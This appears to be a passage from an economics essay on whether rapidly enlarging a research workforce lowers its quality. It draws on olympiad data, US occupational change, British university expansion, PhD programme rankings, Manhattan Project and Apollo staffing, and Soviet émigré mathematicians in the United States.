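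Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from different countries who had the same score in the same year. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to get a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries. They also produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule give these gaps as 34% and 56%, but those figures are differences in logarithms. Contestants from low-income countries who did not become mathematicians were no more likely than their counterparts from high-income countries to be found in other academic subjects or in visible industry jobs.

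Equal scores may not mean equal talent. Contestants from poor countries may have trained harder for the contest, or cared more about its rewards and less about mathematics. But Agarwal and Gaule think training is probably better in rich countries, in which case a contestant from a poor country would be more talented than one from a rich country with the same score.

These people would almost certainly raise the average if they entered research. Olympiad medallists who went on to a mathematics PhD published more and received more citations than graduates of the ten leading mathematics departments. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as those graduates to win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, though that comparison includes only 145 gold medallists with PhDs.

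But there are very few of them. About 520 of the contestants came from low-income countries, so closing the 16-point gap would have produced about 80 more mathematicians over two decades, or four a year. The world's universities awarded at least 89,000 mathematics PhDs between 1990 and 2010. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if contestants from all poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced 10% more publications and received 17% more citations. That is a large gain from a few hundred people, but they would fill almost none of the places created by doubling a workforce.

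The contest also misses most of the talent in poor countries. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists. Much of the talent it misses goes undeveloped, and finding it means reaching children before their mid-teens. Even across all subjects, only about 1,000 students a year win medals at the international science olympiads, according to *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang).

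### Falling discrimination in the American labour market

In 1960, 94% of American doctors and lawyers were white men. By 2010, 62% were. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much the economy gained from such changes. It uses census data on the jobs and pay of black and white men and women in 66 occupations, and treats work at home as an additional occupation.

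Their central assumption is that the talents of women and black men relative to white men did not change over those fifty years. Any change in who did which job must then come from weaker barriers or different preferences. They used pay over people's careers to separate barriers to education and training from discrimination by employers, because poor training lowers a generation's pay for life, while a fall in discrimination raises pay for workers of all ages at once.

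In the main version of their model, falling barriers account for 41.5% of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. The figure is about 20% if people choose jobs purely by taste and not by talent. Much of the gain came from women taking paid work, which is little evidence about quality. Falling barriers account for 24% of the growth in output per worker.

The fall in training barriers alone would have accounted for 40% of the growth in output per worker. But the fall in discrimination alone would have lowered output per worker, by an amount equal to about a tenth of the actual growth, as one would expect if less discrimination brought many weaker workers into paid jobs.

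In the model by Hsieh and colleagues, if the share of women who become lawyers doubles from a low level because employers discriminate less, the average quality of women lawyers falls by about 29%. The newcomers are less talented than the few women who were lawyers before. If the share doubles because women can get legal training more easily, the newcomers are again less talented, but all the women lawyers are better trained. These two effects cancel exactly, so average quality stays the same. The exact cancellation depends on the distribution of talent the model assumes, but the effects would have similar directions under other distributions.

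None of these figures is specific to research, but they suggest that a falling average among women or black researchers would be weak evidence against opening up a field. The average can fall simply because members of these groups no longer have to be exceptional to get in. If the number of posts is limited, removing discrimination raises the average among white men, because the least able of them lose their places.

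### More university places in Britain

In 1963 a British government committee under the economist Lionel Robbins recommended a large expansion of higher education. The Robbins Report argued that there were large "reserves of untapped ability", perhaps greatest among the poor, and that fears that students' average ability would fall were unfounded. The share of people aged 17 to 30 in higher education rose from 5% in 1960 to 43% in 2007.

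Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella (2022), in *College Education, Intelligence, and Disadvantage*, tested Robbins's prediction. They used a large household survey that included tests of memory, reasoning, verbal fluency and numeracy, and compared graduates with the rest of their generation. Graduates' average ability fell by about 13% of a standard deviation, or about two points on an IQ scale, between the students of the 1960s and those of the 1990s and early 2000s.

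The average among non-graduates fell too. The additional students were more able than the average non-graduate but less able than the average graduate, so their move into the graduate group lowered both averages.

Robbins was right that there was untapped ability, but the expansion mostly brought in other people. Ichino and colleagues give the figures in a later RFBerlin summary, *Should we keep expanding the number of university graduates?* The share of graduates in both the most able third and the most disadvantaged third of their generation fell from 12.8% to 10.4%, while the share in both the least able and the least disadvantaged third rose from 5% to 7%.

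Suppose a university admits students whose ability and family advantage add up to at least 130 points. Ruth has 122 points of ability and no family advantage. Simon has 105 points of ability and 20 points of advantage, from good schools and parents who can pay his rent. Neither gets in. If the government creates more places by lowering the threshold to 125, Simon gets in and Ruth does not. If it keeps the threshold at 130 but gives ten points of help to poor students with more than 115 points of ability, Ruth gets in and Simon does not. Both policies expand the university, but only the second removes the barrier that kept Ruth out.

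Ichino and colleagues conclude that British policy was closer to lowering the bar. It reduced entry requirements and non-tuition costs without aiming either change at able students. In their model, an expansion aimed at the most able, with extra help for the disadvantaged among them, would have raised graduates' ability and given poor students a better chance. In Akcigit and colleagues' model of Denmark, helping able students from poor families also works better than simply adding places. Both results come from simulations, and targeting able, poor students is much harder in a real admissions office. The British simulation also represents policies as abstract changes in how hard it is for different people to get a degree.

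The British expansion partly succeeded by Robbins's standard, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still be more people. Even if the number of graduates had only tripled, there would have been about 32 able, disadvantaged graduates for every 13 in the 1960s. Many of these graduates would presumably have missed out if the number of places had stayed the same.

The fall in ability was also small for such a large expansion. If universities had admitted people strictly by test score, going from the top 5% to the top 43% would have lowered the average score by more than one standard deviation. British universities in the 1960s were probably far from choosing strictly by ability, so their students' average ability had less room to fall. The measurements may also understate the fall. The survey began in 2009, so the students of the 1960s took its tests in their mid-fifties or later,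 when health and a lifetime of work could have affected their scores.

Most graduates never do research, so a lower average among them need not mean weaker researchers. PhD programmes that choose well can still take the best from a larger group. Research loses more when people like Ruth never get as far as applying. Extra university places also wouldn't help a child whose talent had gone undeveloped at school. In Bell and colleagues' data, the gap in test scores between rich and poor children widened with age, and by eighth grade, at about 13, it accounted for about half of the gap in who later became an inventor.

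### When the training is weaker

Recruits who are as able as their predecessors can still become weaker researchers if their training is worse. When the intake of PhD students doubles within a decade, most supervisors come from the earlier, smaller cohorts, so each must take on more students or universities must use less experienced supervisors. Worse training would lower output per researcher, but an aptitude test taken at 18 cannot detect that effect.

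Programme quality seems to matter a good deal in economics. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, studied highly ranked applicants to MIT's economics PhD, many of whom went elsewhere. Among graduates whom MIT's admissions committee had ranked similarly and who had applied to similar sets of universities, those from the eight leading American programmes produced 60 to 75% more publications, weighted by journal influence, than those from other American programmes. The gap was much larger before adjusting for MIT's ranking, so a good part of the apparent advantage of top programmes comes from admitting better students.

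Comparable students trained outside the top eight programmes produced about 40% less than those trained in them. If a field had trained everyone in top programmes and then doubled by training the newcomers elsewhere, its average output would fall by about a fifth with no change in talent. Few fields start with all their researchers from top programmes, however. If only a fifth of the original researchers had trained there, the same expansion would lower the average by 6%, because most researchers already had the weaker training.

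The estimate offers only limited support even for this, for two reasons. First, in most years the data cover only the 190 to 200 applicants MIT rated highest, according to Angrist and colleagues' data appendix. Most recruits added by a national expansion would rank far below them, and might gain either more or less from a top programme. Second, applicants with the same rank at MIT may differ in ways that other universities noticed. An applicant rejected by all eight leading programmes was probably weaker than one accepted by several.

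Some of the advantage may come from what happens after the PhD. Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2026), in *Expanding Opportunities*, find that leading advisers give their students a substantial advantage in getting academic jobs, which provide time to publish. The study of MIT applicants found the largest advantage in the five most prestigious journals, where space is limited. If better training mainly helps some economists take that space from others, weaker training for newcomers would reduce the field's total output by less than one would expect from the 40% figure. Angrist and colleagues examined connections to journal editors and the influence of fellow students, but neither seemed to explain the gap.

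The estimate also compares existing programmes with one another, so it cannot show what happens inside a programme as it grows. Angrist and Diederichs provide better evidence on that with their earlier finding that larger classes at the eight leading programmes were just as productive per person. They also found that a minority of advisers did most of the advising, so students were already sharing the most popular supervisors without obvious harm. The evidence that successful advisers cause their students' success was weak, and much of the link between the two could arise because promising students seek out successful advisers.

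This favours enlarging a field's best programmes before opening new ones. But a single university can hire good supervisors from its rivals as it grows, while a country that expands all its programmes at once has to train them or recruit them from abroad.

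## How the Manhattan Project and Apollo staffed up quickly

A national programme with enough money and priority can also grow by hiring good people away from other employers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put Americans on the Moon, both did this. Neither left a systematic measure of recruits' ability by hiring date, so it is hard to say whether standards fell. But the records show how many people joined, what kind of work they did and, for Apollo, where the engineers came from.

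Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers with an average ability of 10. A new programme hires 100 of them, who average 12, and their old employers replace them with 100 new entrants who average 6. The average at those other employers falls from 10 to 9.4. The national average falls to 9.6, the same as if the programme had hired the new entrants itself. The programme has moved the dilution to other work without preventing it. The country still gains if the programme's work matters more than the work those 100 engineers left.

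A programme can also limit the damage from weaker or less experienced recruits by giving them narrower jobs.

### The Manhattan Project's small scientific core

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Less than two years earlier, the bomb had existed mostly on paper. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took this figure from the project's formerly secret personnel history. The same record shows about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, or nearly five for every job at the peak. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of these hires were made before the war ended in August 1945. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000 people, but the hiring record may count anyone who left and came back twice.

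Very few of these people were researchers. Most built or ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Hanford's construction camp alone housed 50,000 people, according to the Department of Energy. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, employed a couple of thousand people at most, or under 2% of the peak workforce. Other scientists worked on the project at universities such as Columbia and Chicago, but researchers were still a small part of the total.

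Los Alamos could choose senior scientists whose ability was already well known. Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher, who both led divisions there, were Cornell physicists who had been working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they moved, Cornell and the radar work lost two leading physicists.

The laboratory also got younger staff from the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit for soldiers with scientific or technical training. Conscription let the Army search a very large pool for people with the right education and assign them to the project, even if they would have chosen a better-paid job in peacetime, such as one in finance.

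The project was less selective when it hired construction and plant workers. It rejected many applicants after background checks, but the checks tested loyalty more than skill. It also dismissed many people after hiring them. At Hanford, an average of 20% of construction workers left each month, with three resigning for every one dismissed. About a quarter of the dismissals were for unsatisfactory work and the rest were for chronic absence, so the project dismissed roughly 1% of these workers a month for poor work. Turnover among the people who ran the Oak Ridge plants was lower, at 6.6% a month, but dismissals made up over 40% of it.

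These averages cover the whole project, including its decline after the war. They are also for construction and plant workers, so they don't show whether the physicists who joined in 1945 were weaker than those who joined in 1943.

### How fast NASA and its contractors grew

Apollo's records are more useful because NASA counted scientists and engineers separately from other staff. NASA began in October 1958 with about 8,000 people from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's aviation research body. In July 1960 the Army transferred another 4,256, including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and his team. After President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in May 1961, NASA had to do most of its own recruiting.

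*NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) shows that NASA hired 15,750 permanent employees between June 1961 and June 1963, almost as many as the 16,536 it had at the start. Its scientists and engineers rose from 5,765 to 10,978 over those two years, so at least 47% of them were newcomers by the end. Some parts of the agency grew even faster, such as the launch centre in Florida, which expanded from about 200 civil servants to 2,900 in seven years, according to *Apollo Program Management, Kennedy Space Center, Florida*.

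Most of the growth was outside NASA. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that the contractor workforce rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. The table's counts of scientists and engineers come from Levine's official history, *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982), and include everyone in a technical job that required a four-year degree.

| June | NASA's own scientists and engineers | Contractors' scientists and engineers | Total | Share of everyone on NASA work |
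|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3,500 | 7,300 | 10,800 | 23% |
| 1962 | 8,200 | 25,000 | 33,200 | 24% |
| 1964 | 12,400 | 68,800 | 81,200 | 21% |
| 1966 | 14,300 | 77,400 | 91,700 | 23% |
| 1968 | 13,700 | 51,400 | 65,100 | 26% |

The total rose about 8.5-fold in six years. These figures cover all of NASA's work, and Apollo never took more than 60% of the agency's effort. Some 420,000 people of all kinds were working directly or indirectly for NASA at the beginning of 1966, but only 218,000 by 1969.

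### Where the engineers came from

About 70% of the scientists and engineers NASA hired in its main recruiting campaigns came from industry or elsewhere in the federal government. The government supplied 40% and industry 32% in 1961–62, compared with 29% and 41% in 1963–64. Only about a fifth of the recruits in each period were new graduates. NASA's contractors hired mainly from other companies or moved people from their other plants and divisions.

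So NASA mostly recruited people who already had jobs, such as the 100 engineers. Critics at the time accused it of taking talent that other fields needed more. Levine replies that the country had no policy for distributing scientists and engineers, so each agency was free to recruit for its own needs. He adds that NASA and its contractors needed only 5.4% of the nation's scientists and engineers in 1965, up from 0.7% in 1960.

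But other employers would have noticed the growth in NASA's needs more than NASA's share of the total. By Levine's figures, national requirements rose by 385,000 between 1960 and 1965, and NASA accounted for about 76,000 of that, or a fifth. This fraction is approximate because the national figures lie on a straight line between an estimate for 1960 and a projection for 1970. The figures also measure only the number of people, so they wouldn't show whether NASA tended to take the best ones.

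Between 1955 and early 1960, NASA and its predecessor, NACA, lost more than 250 middle-ranking and senior people to better-paying employers in industry. They had a median of 11 years' service, and 73 of them went to three companies. Congress responded by letting NASA fill some positions outside the normal civil service pay rules, 260 at first and 425 by October 1961. These positions never made up much more than 2% of the agency's staff, but they helped it compete for the people who would lead the programme.

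The armed forces lost people to NASA too. According to Levine, it was common knowledge in the services that when they lent NASA an outstanding officer, "that is the last they see of him". The number of officers on loan to the agency rose from 77 at the end of 1960 to 323 at the end of 1966. Many had managed weapons projects, experience that was scarce among civilians. One, the Air Force general Samuel Phillips, ran the Apollo programme. Many others later resigned their commissions to work in industry.

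### Fears of a shortage

In 1962 the President's Science Advisory Committee warned of severe shortages of scientists and engineers unless the country trained more of them, especially at doctoral level. It called for immediate federal spending on research, training grants and new centres of excellence, according to a blog post on the *1962 PSAC Report* (2016).

The worry was partly about who would teach the next generation. The National Academies' *Utilization and the Colleges and Universities* argued that universities would need to keep a substantial fraction of new graduate-degree holders because demand for both teaching and research was growing. Elsewhere in the same report, the National Academies named missiles and the lunar project as the main reasons so many scientists and engineers worked on defence and space. In April 1964, President Johnson set up a committee on the country's manpower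 needs. According to Physics Today's *President's Committee on Manpower* (1964), one of the first topics the committee expected to consider was how to staff federal programmes and still leave enough college teachers.

If the best potential teachers had gone to work on rockets, later cohorts of engineers could have been worse trained, even if they were just as able. But these documents record fears and forecasts, and none of them measures what universities or other employers lost. The science advisers were also recommending more money for science, which gave them some reason to stress the danger.

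James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, wrote in a foreword to Levine's book that the agency had tried not to weaken the organisations it worked with. NASA supported graduate training through its Sustaining University Program, but this could do little to staff Apollo in time, because a student who began a doctorate in 1962 would have finished at about the time the workforce peaked in 1966. The training was more useful for replacing people whom the space programme had already taken.

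Earlier government spending had done more to enlarge the pool. Fries's *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* (1992), another official history, describes Hank Smith, a Navy fighter pilot in the Korean War who went to the University of Florida on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education. He later became an engineer at the Kennedy Space Center. Someone like him might never have become an engineer without that support.

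NASA made much less use of women and black Americans. Its workforce in the 1960s was mostly white and male, especially in senior jobs. ERE's *Recruiting for Apollo*, an article in a trade publication for recruiters, reports that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama began recruiting at historically black colleges in 1964, but its recruiter hired only seven students, who became the first black trainee engineers.

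### Narrower jobs

NASA also divided the work between its own staff and its contractors. NACA had done most of its research in its own laboratories, but about 90% of NASA's spending went to outside suppliers. *The Program Management Concept* describes how NASA split work on the Saturn V, the rocket for the Moon missions, among several companies. Boeing built the first stage, North American Aviation the second and Douglas the third. More than 250 subcontractors made parts to exact specifications. An engineer at one of these firms could do useful work without understanding the whole rocket.

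At its own centres, NASA hired contractors for routine tasks such as data processing, computer programming and maintenance, and kept more of its own people for technical direction. Tradesmen and labourers fell from 45% of its staff in 1958 to 26% at the end of 1962, while scientists and engineers rose from 33% to 36%, and to 40% by 1967. Contractors employed about two scientists and engineers for each one at NASA in 1960, and more than five in 1966.

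The share of scientists and engineers in NASA's whole workforce barely changed. Among contractors, it was 20% in 1960 and 19% in 1965. The share should have fallen if NASA had coped with a shortage by giving each engineer a growing number of less-qualified helpers. So if the programme did make more use of less able people in narrow jobs, most of them must have been scientists and engineers themselves.

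Fries interviewed engineers who remembered a change of this kind. William McIver joined NACA's Lewis laboratory in 1957, when someone with only a bachelor's degree could start on research right away. His small group designed its own rocket engine and instruments, chose the fuels and analysed the results. Many years later he met a new graduate who was going to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to write software for one part of a data analysis. He thought the project was extremely important but that she had little way of seeing why.

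This contrast spans decades, so it is weak evidence about what happened between 1961 and 1966. Spacecraft also became much more complicated, which would have narrowed engineers' jobs even if every recruit had been as able as McIver.

People in routine jobs did not necessarily have less ability. NACA had employed pools of women, known as "computers", to do calculations by hand and with desk machines. Sandra Jansen joined the pool at Lewis in 1947, and she and her colleagues had trained in mathematics. Fries describes the pools as both an occupational ghetto and a haven for women with a talent for engineering. When electronic computers arrived in the 1960s, men with mathematics degrees began to displace the older women. Discrimination probably influenced who did this work as much as ability did, so the laboratories may have been wasting talent they already had.

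NASA also had reasons unrelated to skill for using contractors. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, Albert Siepert, a deputy director at Kennedy Space Center, defended the practice to members of Congress. Apollo employment had risen to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 in 18 months, and he said this would have disrupted the civil service if the workers had been government employees. Between 1966 and 1968, the number of scientists and engineers at contractors fell by a third, while the number at NASA fell by only 4%.

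### How good the late recruits were

The indirect evidence about quality is mixed. In 1949 and 1950, NACA's leaders decided to fill their new higher-paid positions from within. They thought that anyone they could recruit from outside would probably be less qualified than their own branch chiefs, and that paying such recruits more would make existing staff resign. This suggests that the people NACA could have hired next, at the pay it could then offer, were weaker than its existing staff. But this was the leaders' opinion a decade before Apollo, when the agency had much less money and prestige.

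Apollo probably attracted a better field of applicants. The astronauts were already famous from earlier missions, and ERE describes students lining up to shake their hands when they visited campuses to help recruit. A larger field would have helped NASA expand without lowering its standard, although the astronauts' fame may have attracted weak applicants as well as strong ones.

If the hiring rush had brought in many people who could not do the work, resignations and dismissals should have risen soon afterwards. The staff records show that between 6 and 8% of permanent employees left in each half-year from mid-1961 to the end of 1965, with no clear upward trend. This is some evidence against a collapse in standards, but a moderate decline could easily have left the rate unchanged, since a mediocre engineer in a secure government job has little reason to leave.

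Better evidence may have existed at the time. From 1962, NASA administered and marked its own civil service examination for technical and managerial staff, part of which assessed whether applicants understood how research organisations work. Comparing the marks of people hired in 1962 with those of people hired in 1966 could show whether the standard at entry had changed, provided the examiners had not become more lenient.

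The success of the two programmes is much weaker evidence. Both were mainly engineering efforts with fixed goals, so managers could break the work into parts, specify what each part had to do and test it. A few very good people could choose the overall design, and many more could succeed by doing well-defined jobs carefully. Few of those jobs needed much research judgement. The Moon landing shows that the people who joined in 1965 were good enough for the work NASA gave them, but it might have gone just as well if they had been somewhat less able than those who joined in 1961.

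## When the newcomers are better than the incumbents: Soviet mathematicians in America

Managers at NACA worried that new hires would be weaker than their existing staff. The opposite happened in American mathematics in the 1990s, when a few hundred excellent mathematicians arrived from the former Soviet Union. Recruits like these raise average ability, so if output per researcher falls after they arrive, dilution cannot be the reason.

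The economists Borjas and Doran found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that total output hardly grew. The émigrés published a great deal, but Americans who worked on similar problems published less than before.

### How good the émigrés were

Borjas and Doran used the American Mathematical Society's publication records to count 29,392 mathematicians who were based mainly in the United States and had published at least once between 1970 and 1989. They also found 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the country when the Soviet Union collapsed.

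| Average papers per person | 1978–1991 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet émigrés to the United States | 17.8 | 27.2 |
| Soviet mathematicians who stayed | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| American incumbents | 6.7 | 6.8 |

After they moved, the émigrés published four times as much as the average American mathematician. This somewhat overstates their lead, because Borjas and Doran located people by the addresses on their papers. An émigré who gave up research on arrival is missing from the data, while an American who gave it up is counted as publishing nothing. But even before they moved, the émigrés had published about 10 more papers each than the colleagues they left behind.

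If the incumbents' output had not changed, adding these 336 people would have raised the average for 1992–2008 from 6.8 papers to 7.0.

### Comparing Americans in different fields

Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades. In 1936, *Pravda* attacked the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin, partly for saving his main results for foreign journals. He survived, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost entirely in Russian, in domestic journals. By the late 1980s they were writing 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics.

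Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with that in mind. After 1992, the number of new rivals they faced varied widely by field. In the ten most Soviet fields, mathematicians from the Soviet Union eventually wrote about 12 papers in the United States for every 100 by their colleagues there. In the ten most American fields, the figure stayed below 4.

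The same Americans also had the most to learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, could help because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Reshetikhin also took a job at Harvard that an American might otherwise have had.

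To find out whether help or competition mattered more, Borjas and Doran gave each American a score for overlap with Soviet research. They took the share of the person's pre-1990 papers in each of 63 fields and correlated these shares with those for Soviet mathematics as a whole. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. They then fitted the equation

papers in a year = personal level + year effect + experience effect + β × overlap × after,

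where "after" is 1 from 1992 onwards and 0 before. The personal level allows for some people always publishing more than others, and the year effect for anything that affected all American mathematicians equally. β therefore shows whether people with more overlap did better or worse after 1992 than people with less.

The estimate of β is −0.133, with a standard error of 0.036. Going from no overlap to full overlap reduced a mathematician's output by about 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers over the 17 years from 1992 to 2008. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers that the average American mathematician published in that time.

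But hardly anyone had full overlap. Among the ten Americans who published most between 1960 and 1989, overlap scores ranged from −0.04 for Frank Harary to 0.63 for Avner Friedman. The average American who supervised doctoral students scored 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers over 17 years, or 3%.

Soviet-style fields might also have lost funding or gone out of fashion at about the same time. But Borjas and Doran got almost the same estimate when they allowed for year-to-year changes specific to each field.

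### Highly cited papers, jobs and students

A fall in the number of papers would matter less if the incumbents' best work had improved. Borjas and Doran therefore counted papers that were among the most cited of their year, and compared each group of Americans before and after 1992. For the quarter with the highest overlap scores, the expected number of papers fell by about 18% in the top 10% and by about 15% in the top 5%. (These percentages come from the results table, but the article's text attaches the larger estimate to the top 5%.) The number in the top 1% fell by about 11%, but there were so few of these papers that the fall could easily be chance. The quarter with the lowest scores showed no clear change.

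About 3% of the incumbents wrote papers with an émigré. Among incumbents with high overlap, these coauthors produced as many highly cited papers after 1992 as before, while the rest produced fewer. Working with an émigré may have protected them, but émigrés may also have chosen coauthors who would have done well anyway.

Young mathematicians suffered most. Among people with less than ten years' experience, those with full overlap were three times as likely to stop publishing in any given year after 1992 as those with none. For people with more experience, the difference was much smaller and could be due to chance.

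Americans also changed jobs more often if their university later hired an émigré. The chance of moving was 10 percentage points higher for those who had first published after 1980, while older colleagues were unaffected. Borjas and Doran report that, relative to where they had started, people who left these universities moved to places that published 91% fewer papers than the places other movers went to. This is weak evidence that the émigrés did harm. The universities that hired them included many of the best, and people who leave a top university usually go to a lesser one. The calculation doesn't adjust for the standing of the university they left.

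Students of the émigrés published about 0.23 more papers a year than other students, and the advantage was just as large among students at the same university. Good students may have sought out famous advisers, so better teaching may not explain the whole advantage. Only 3% of students had a Soviet adviser after 1992, so the advantage adds just 0.007 papers a year to the average for all students. Borjas and Doran estimate a larger loss among students of Americans whose interests overlapped with the émigrés', equal to 0.038 papers a year when averaged over all students. But when they compared earlier and later students of the same adviser, the estimated loss shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

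### Did total output grow?

Borjas and Doran used each incumbent's record from 1970 to 1991 to predict how much that person would have published from 1992 to 1999 if nothing had changed.

| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −1,047 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +87 |
| Incumbents with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +353 |
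| All incumbents | 9,482 | 8,875 | −607 |
| Émigrés | – | 371 | +371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | −236 |

If the émigrés had simply added their papers to everyone else's, the total would have risen by 4%. Instead it was 2% below the prediction, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The incumbents' shortfall of 607 papers is too large to be explained by chance.

How Borjas and Doran formed these groups may exaggerate the effect. They used a different measure of overlap here. For each field, they took the share of the American's papers in that field and the share of Soviet papers in it, then added up the smaller of the two across all fields. Someone who had worked only on partial differential equations, one of the two most popular Soviet fields, would score at most about 0.11. Scoring much higher required papers in several fields, and people who work in many fields publish far more,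 which is why the top quarter's predicted output is more than five times the bottom quarter's.

The top quarter therefore included many people who had published unusually often before 1990. For some, this was a temporary high, and their output would probably have fallen even if no émigrés had come. Similarly, people who had published unusually little would tend to do better than predicted. The bottom quarter beat its prediction by 39%, which is hard to explain by the arrival of Soviet mathematicians who worked on other subjects.

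Comparing countries helps to check this, because a good run should end the same way everywhere. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries, using the same measure of overlap. Mathematicians with high overlap showed a loss in Britain and France, which each received more than 70 émigrés, but not in Japan, which received seven, or China, which received none. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, the loss was larger where the émigrés added more to the existing supply of talent.

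The pattern is much weaker across all 26 countries. In Israel, the émigrés equalled 12% of the existing mathematicians, compared with 1.5% in the United States, but the estimated loss was smaller and could be due to chance. India received only eight émigrés and had a loss nearly as large as America's. Competition from émigrés probably reduced some Americans' output, but perhaps by fewer than 607 papers a year.

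The long-run result is less clear. Borjas and Doran also used data up to 2008 to estimate what would have happened if overlap had made no difference after 1992. They estimated that the total was 284 papers a year, or about 4%, higher than it would have been without the émigrés. This gain was not statistically significant, with a 95% range from a loss of 42 papers to a gain of 610. The émigrés published 433 papers a year in this period, so the range includes both no increase in the total and the full addition of their work. The incumbents' estimated loss fell to 149 papers a year, which was also not significant.

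### Too few jobs, or too little journal space?

Borjas and Doran think that the Americans gained new ideas, but that a shortage of jobs, journal space and readers' attention outweighed the benefit. Mathematics departments that awarded PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. At the 82 best of these departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university mathematics also fell slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American universities, and all of them refused.

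Jobs immediately became scarce for new graduates. Citizens of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe took 13% of new faculty jobs in 1991–92, and unemployment among new mathematics PhDs reached 12%.

But a fixed number of jobs should not stop output from growing when the newcomers are better. Suppose a field has 100 research posts, and each holder writes one paper a year. Ten émigrés, who each write three papers a year, then replace ten of the incumbents, who stop publishing. The remaining 90 incumbents write 90 papers and the émigrés write 30, so the field's output rises to 120. If journals will print only 100 papers a year, however, the number published stays at 100.

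The actual figures also suggest that jobs were not the only constraint. Before 1992, the average incumbent published about half a paper a year. If each of the 336 émigrés had displaced one such person, who then stopped publishing, the incumbents would have lost about 160 papers a year. People in research posts published more than this average, so the loss could have been two or three times as large, but a loss of 607 would still be hard to reach.

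Competition for journal space could account for more of the loss, because it didn't come only from the émigrés. More than 700 Soviet mathematicians moved to other countries, and over 11,000 stayed at home and were now free to send papers to Western journals. All of them could take space from Americans without coming to the United States. Borjas and Doran found some support for this when they compared countries. On two of their three measures of overlap, losses were clearly larger where mathematicians published in more international journals.

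*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) reports that many mathematicians moved between fields after the Soviet influx. Their later review, *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (2014), adds that established Americans tended to move away from Soviet-style topics and that new graduates avoided them in their dissertations. Borjas and Doran take this as separate evidence that competition outweighed new ideas, since mathematicians would have moved towards these topics if the newcomers had made work on them easier. This is good evidence about careers, but a topic can become a worse choice for someone who needs a job even while the field makes faster progress on it.

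### What the number of papers leaves out

If journal space was the main limit, the number of papers is a poor measure of how much new mathematics was produced. Editors who receive better submissions can print the same number of papers and reject the weakest, so knowledge grows faster while the count stays flat. A crowding exponent estimated from paper counts would then be too low, because some of the apparent crowding would come from the journals rather than the research.

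Citations are meant to measure quality, and Borjas and Doran found that total citations were 1,418 a year higher than predicted, or about 4%. The margin of error was more than three times as large as this gain, so the result is compatible with a substantial improvement or decline. They conclude that there is a plausible but weak case that slightly more interesting theorems replaced slightly less interesting ones. They point out that even then something is lost, because a theorem that nobody proves cannot become the basis for a more important one.

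Americans made more use of Soviet work after 1990. Its share of the citations in American papers roughly tripled, and the share going to Soviet papers written before the collapse rose by 40% relative to the earlier trend. Many of these older papers had been available in English for years, so personal contact seems to have helped Americans find or understand them.

New knowledge can also lead researchers to work in larger teams. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew more in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, including outside the United States. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), reports that researchers in these subfields also increased their citations to Soviet work more than others did. Agrawal and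 colleagues attribute the larger teams to the burden of knowledge, arguing that when there is suddenly more to learn, it helps to divide the learning among several people.

This finding is further evidence that the new ideas spread, and time spent learning them could have temporarily reduced the number of papers. Borjas and Doran also gave every co-author full credit for a paper, so larger teams would have raised the output they measured. The number of separate papers by Americans in Soviet-style fields may therefore have fallen by more than they measured.

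The migration also had effects outside American mathematics. The émigrés' output rose by about a quarter, from 1.3 papers a year to 1.6, while the output of the colleagues who stayed behind fell by about a quarter. If the émigrés' output would have fallen as much at home, their move increased the world's output even if America's did not change. This is uncertain, because the émigrés were better to begin with and mathematicians who stopped publishing are missing from the data. Some displaced Americans went into finance, and Borjas and Doran did not measure what they produced there.

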